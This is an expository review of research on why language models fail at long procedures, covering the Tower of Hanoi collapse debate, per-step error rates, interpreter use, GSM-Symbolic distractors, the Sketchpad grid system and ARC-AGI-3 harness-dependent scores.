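Researchers can make a puzzle harder without changing its rules. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary mathematics tests offer little control of this kind. The best-known puzzle of this kind is the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

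In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later re-examination, the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi came at around eight disks. The models also wrote fewer tokens on puzzles they could no longer solve.

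One reply was that the models had reached their output limits on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) points out that the test required the full list of moves at each step. At 10 tokens per move, writing the 255 moves for eight disks once takes about 2,550 tokens, while rewriting the list after every move takes about 326,000. Output limits could therefore explain failures at eight disks only if the model kept rewriting the list. For 15 disks, even a single list would need about 330,000 tokens.

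Critics also found that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and the rules limit who may be with members of other pairs when their own partner is absent. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. The original test counted failures on such puzzles as errors.

A third objection was that long answers give a model more chances to make a mistake, since it normally chooses each token partly at random. Shojaee and colleagues responded by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token. It then failed completely at eight disks. With partly random choices, it had solved eight disks 18.2% of the time and failed completely only at nine.

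These figures don't rule out a small, constant error rate, because a model that always picks the most likely token can still make mistakes. If errors are independent, a success rate of 18.2% over 255 moves means each move is right about 99.3% of the time. At that accuracy, the success rate would be 43% with seven disks and 3% with nine. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move looks like a sudden collapse.

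But this explanation does not account for the models' failures on two shorter puzzles, a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves and a checker-jumping puzzle that takes 24. A model with 99.3% accuracy per move would solve an 11-move puzzle about 93% of the time. These puzzles are hard because the player has to find the right moves, whereas a simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi.

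*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), one of the critical replies, agrees that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. Even allowing for the objections, these models failed on some short, solvable puzzles and were unreliable at carrying out long procedures. The results do not show that the models had not learned the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also found fairly low limits on tasks that require a model to track an exact state. It estimated them at 31 steps for OpenAI's o3-mini, 29 for o3 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.5. One task was to rearrange items by swapping neighbours, which again requires the model to find the right steps as well as carry them out. These limits are far below the hundreds of columns that newer models can add without an error, so a step count means little unless we know what each step involves.

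### Knowing the steps and carrying them out

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total task to test execution separately from planning and knowledge. They gave each model a table that paired words with numbers, and the prompt at every turn specified which words' numbers to add to the total.

Larger models kept a running total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Thinking before answering helped greatly, and GPT-5 with thinking could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one reply. These results suggest that a model can fail a long task through errors in steps it knows how to do. But the task was addition in a fixed format, and StateBench shows that newer models can still lose track of a long series of changes.

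An example in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows how one wrong step can spoil the rest of a solution. The small model Qwen3-4B was given a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 127 moves to solve. At move 23, it placed the fifth-smallest disk on the third-smallest. It continued with invalid moves, and at move 63 its output stated that the puzzle was solved.

One remedy is to give the model each step as a separate problem, so that an earlier error is less likely to affect a new step. *LEAD* (2026) found that this made execution much more reliable than merely shortening the text the model reads. However, some other part of the system then has to keep the correct state and pass it on.

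### Letting a program do the work

A model with access to an interpreter can write a program instead of carrying out the procedure itself. One line of Python can add whole numbers of any length, because the interpreter uses more memory for longer numbers.

The same is true of the Tower of Hanoi, where a function of a few lines prints the moves for any number of disks. The *Comment* asked several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, to write such a function for 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the solution would have meant writing out 32,767 moves. The test was preliminary, and the models may have remembered the function, which is a common textbook exercise. The result also doesn't show that the models could execute such a program themselves.

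A model with access to an interpreter can still get the wrong answer. It may copy a long number incorrectly, not use the interpreter, or choose an operation that follows a different rule from the one the task requires. For example, JavaScript's standard number type has limited precision, so adding 1 to 9,007,199,254,740,992 leaves it unchanged.

The most basic problem is translating a question into the right calculation. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) tested this by changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Accuracy varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. Some of this variation is due to chance, since a model with a true accuracy of 90% would vary by about three percentage points between random sets of 100 problems.

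Adding an irrelevant remark had a larger effect, reducing accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones. An interpreter would not prevent this error, because it would correctly evaluate 44 + 58 + 88 − 5 as 185.

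These models date from 2024, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones. Reasoning models later did better on such problems, and researchers turned to puzzles partly because they could control the difficulty. But the distinction between translating a problem and calculating the answer still applies.

Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, makes it possible to measure the two separately. It keeps the calculation on a grid, and a neural network with about 0.8 billion weights reads three cells at a time. For addition, the cells hold two digits and a carry. The network gives the result for that column, and a conventional program writes it down and moves to the next column.

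Addition has only 242 possible views, made up of the 200 column cases and those with blank cells. With the other arithmetic operations, the total is 2,446, and Mohsenvand checked the network on every one. Because the network receives no other input, passing this check guarantees the right result at every length, provided that the surrounding program is correct and the hardware gives nearly the same internal scores as in the check. The system solved all 220 problems in the comparison, whereas the same network without the extra training solved at most 23.

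Mohsenvand also proves that no finite set of tests can provide such a guarantee if each step may depend on all earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. This is the same difficulty as in the quaddition argument. Sketchpad avoids it by limiting what the network can read, but a person has to write the program that arranges the steps.

The guarantee does not cover the choice of calculation. A version of the model trained to use the grid in conversation wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, it was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than the original model. Larger models might translate problems into calculations more accurately, but exact arithmetic cannot correct a wrongly chosen calculation.

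### Games with unknown rules

In all of these tests, the model has either already learned the rule or is given it in writing. ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules by playing games. Each game has fixed rules and a goal, but the player must discover both without instructions. The benchmark comes from ARC Prize, co-founded by François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that smooth networks could not learn most programs.

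Scores on ARC-AGI-3 compare the number of actions a player uses with a human baseline. When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's launch paper as revised in April. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own system for managing context.

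The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same kind of change raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

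With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many reports gave Astra's score as 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this score came from a different harness than Sol's. The gain with the standard harness is still large, and it is strong evidence against the view that language models can only apply rules they have already seen. Astra kept notes on objects, coordinates and the effects of actions in a compact notation that it made up during the games.

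The result is weaker evidence of whether models can follow a known rule through a long calculation. The game shows its current state after every move, so the model can notice an error and correct its description of the rules. In a 1,000-digit sum, the model gets no such feedback when it misses a carry. A player can also score well despite a few wasted moves, whereas one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. ARC Prize notes that all the games have deterministic rules and definite goals, and that a high score does not prove general intelligence.

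In another test, Astra could run code while it played. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to plan a route, handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened in the game. The interpreter could follow Astra's version of the rules exactly, and mismatches with the game showed where that version was wrong.
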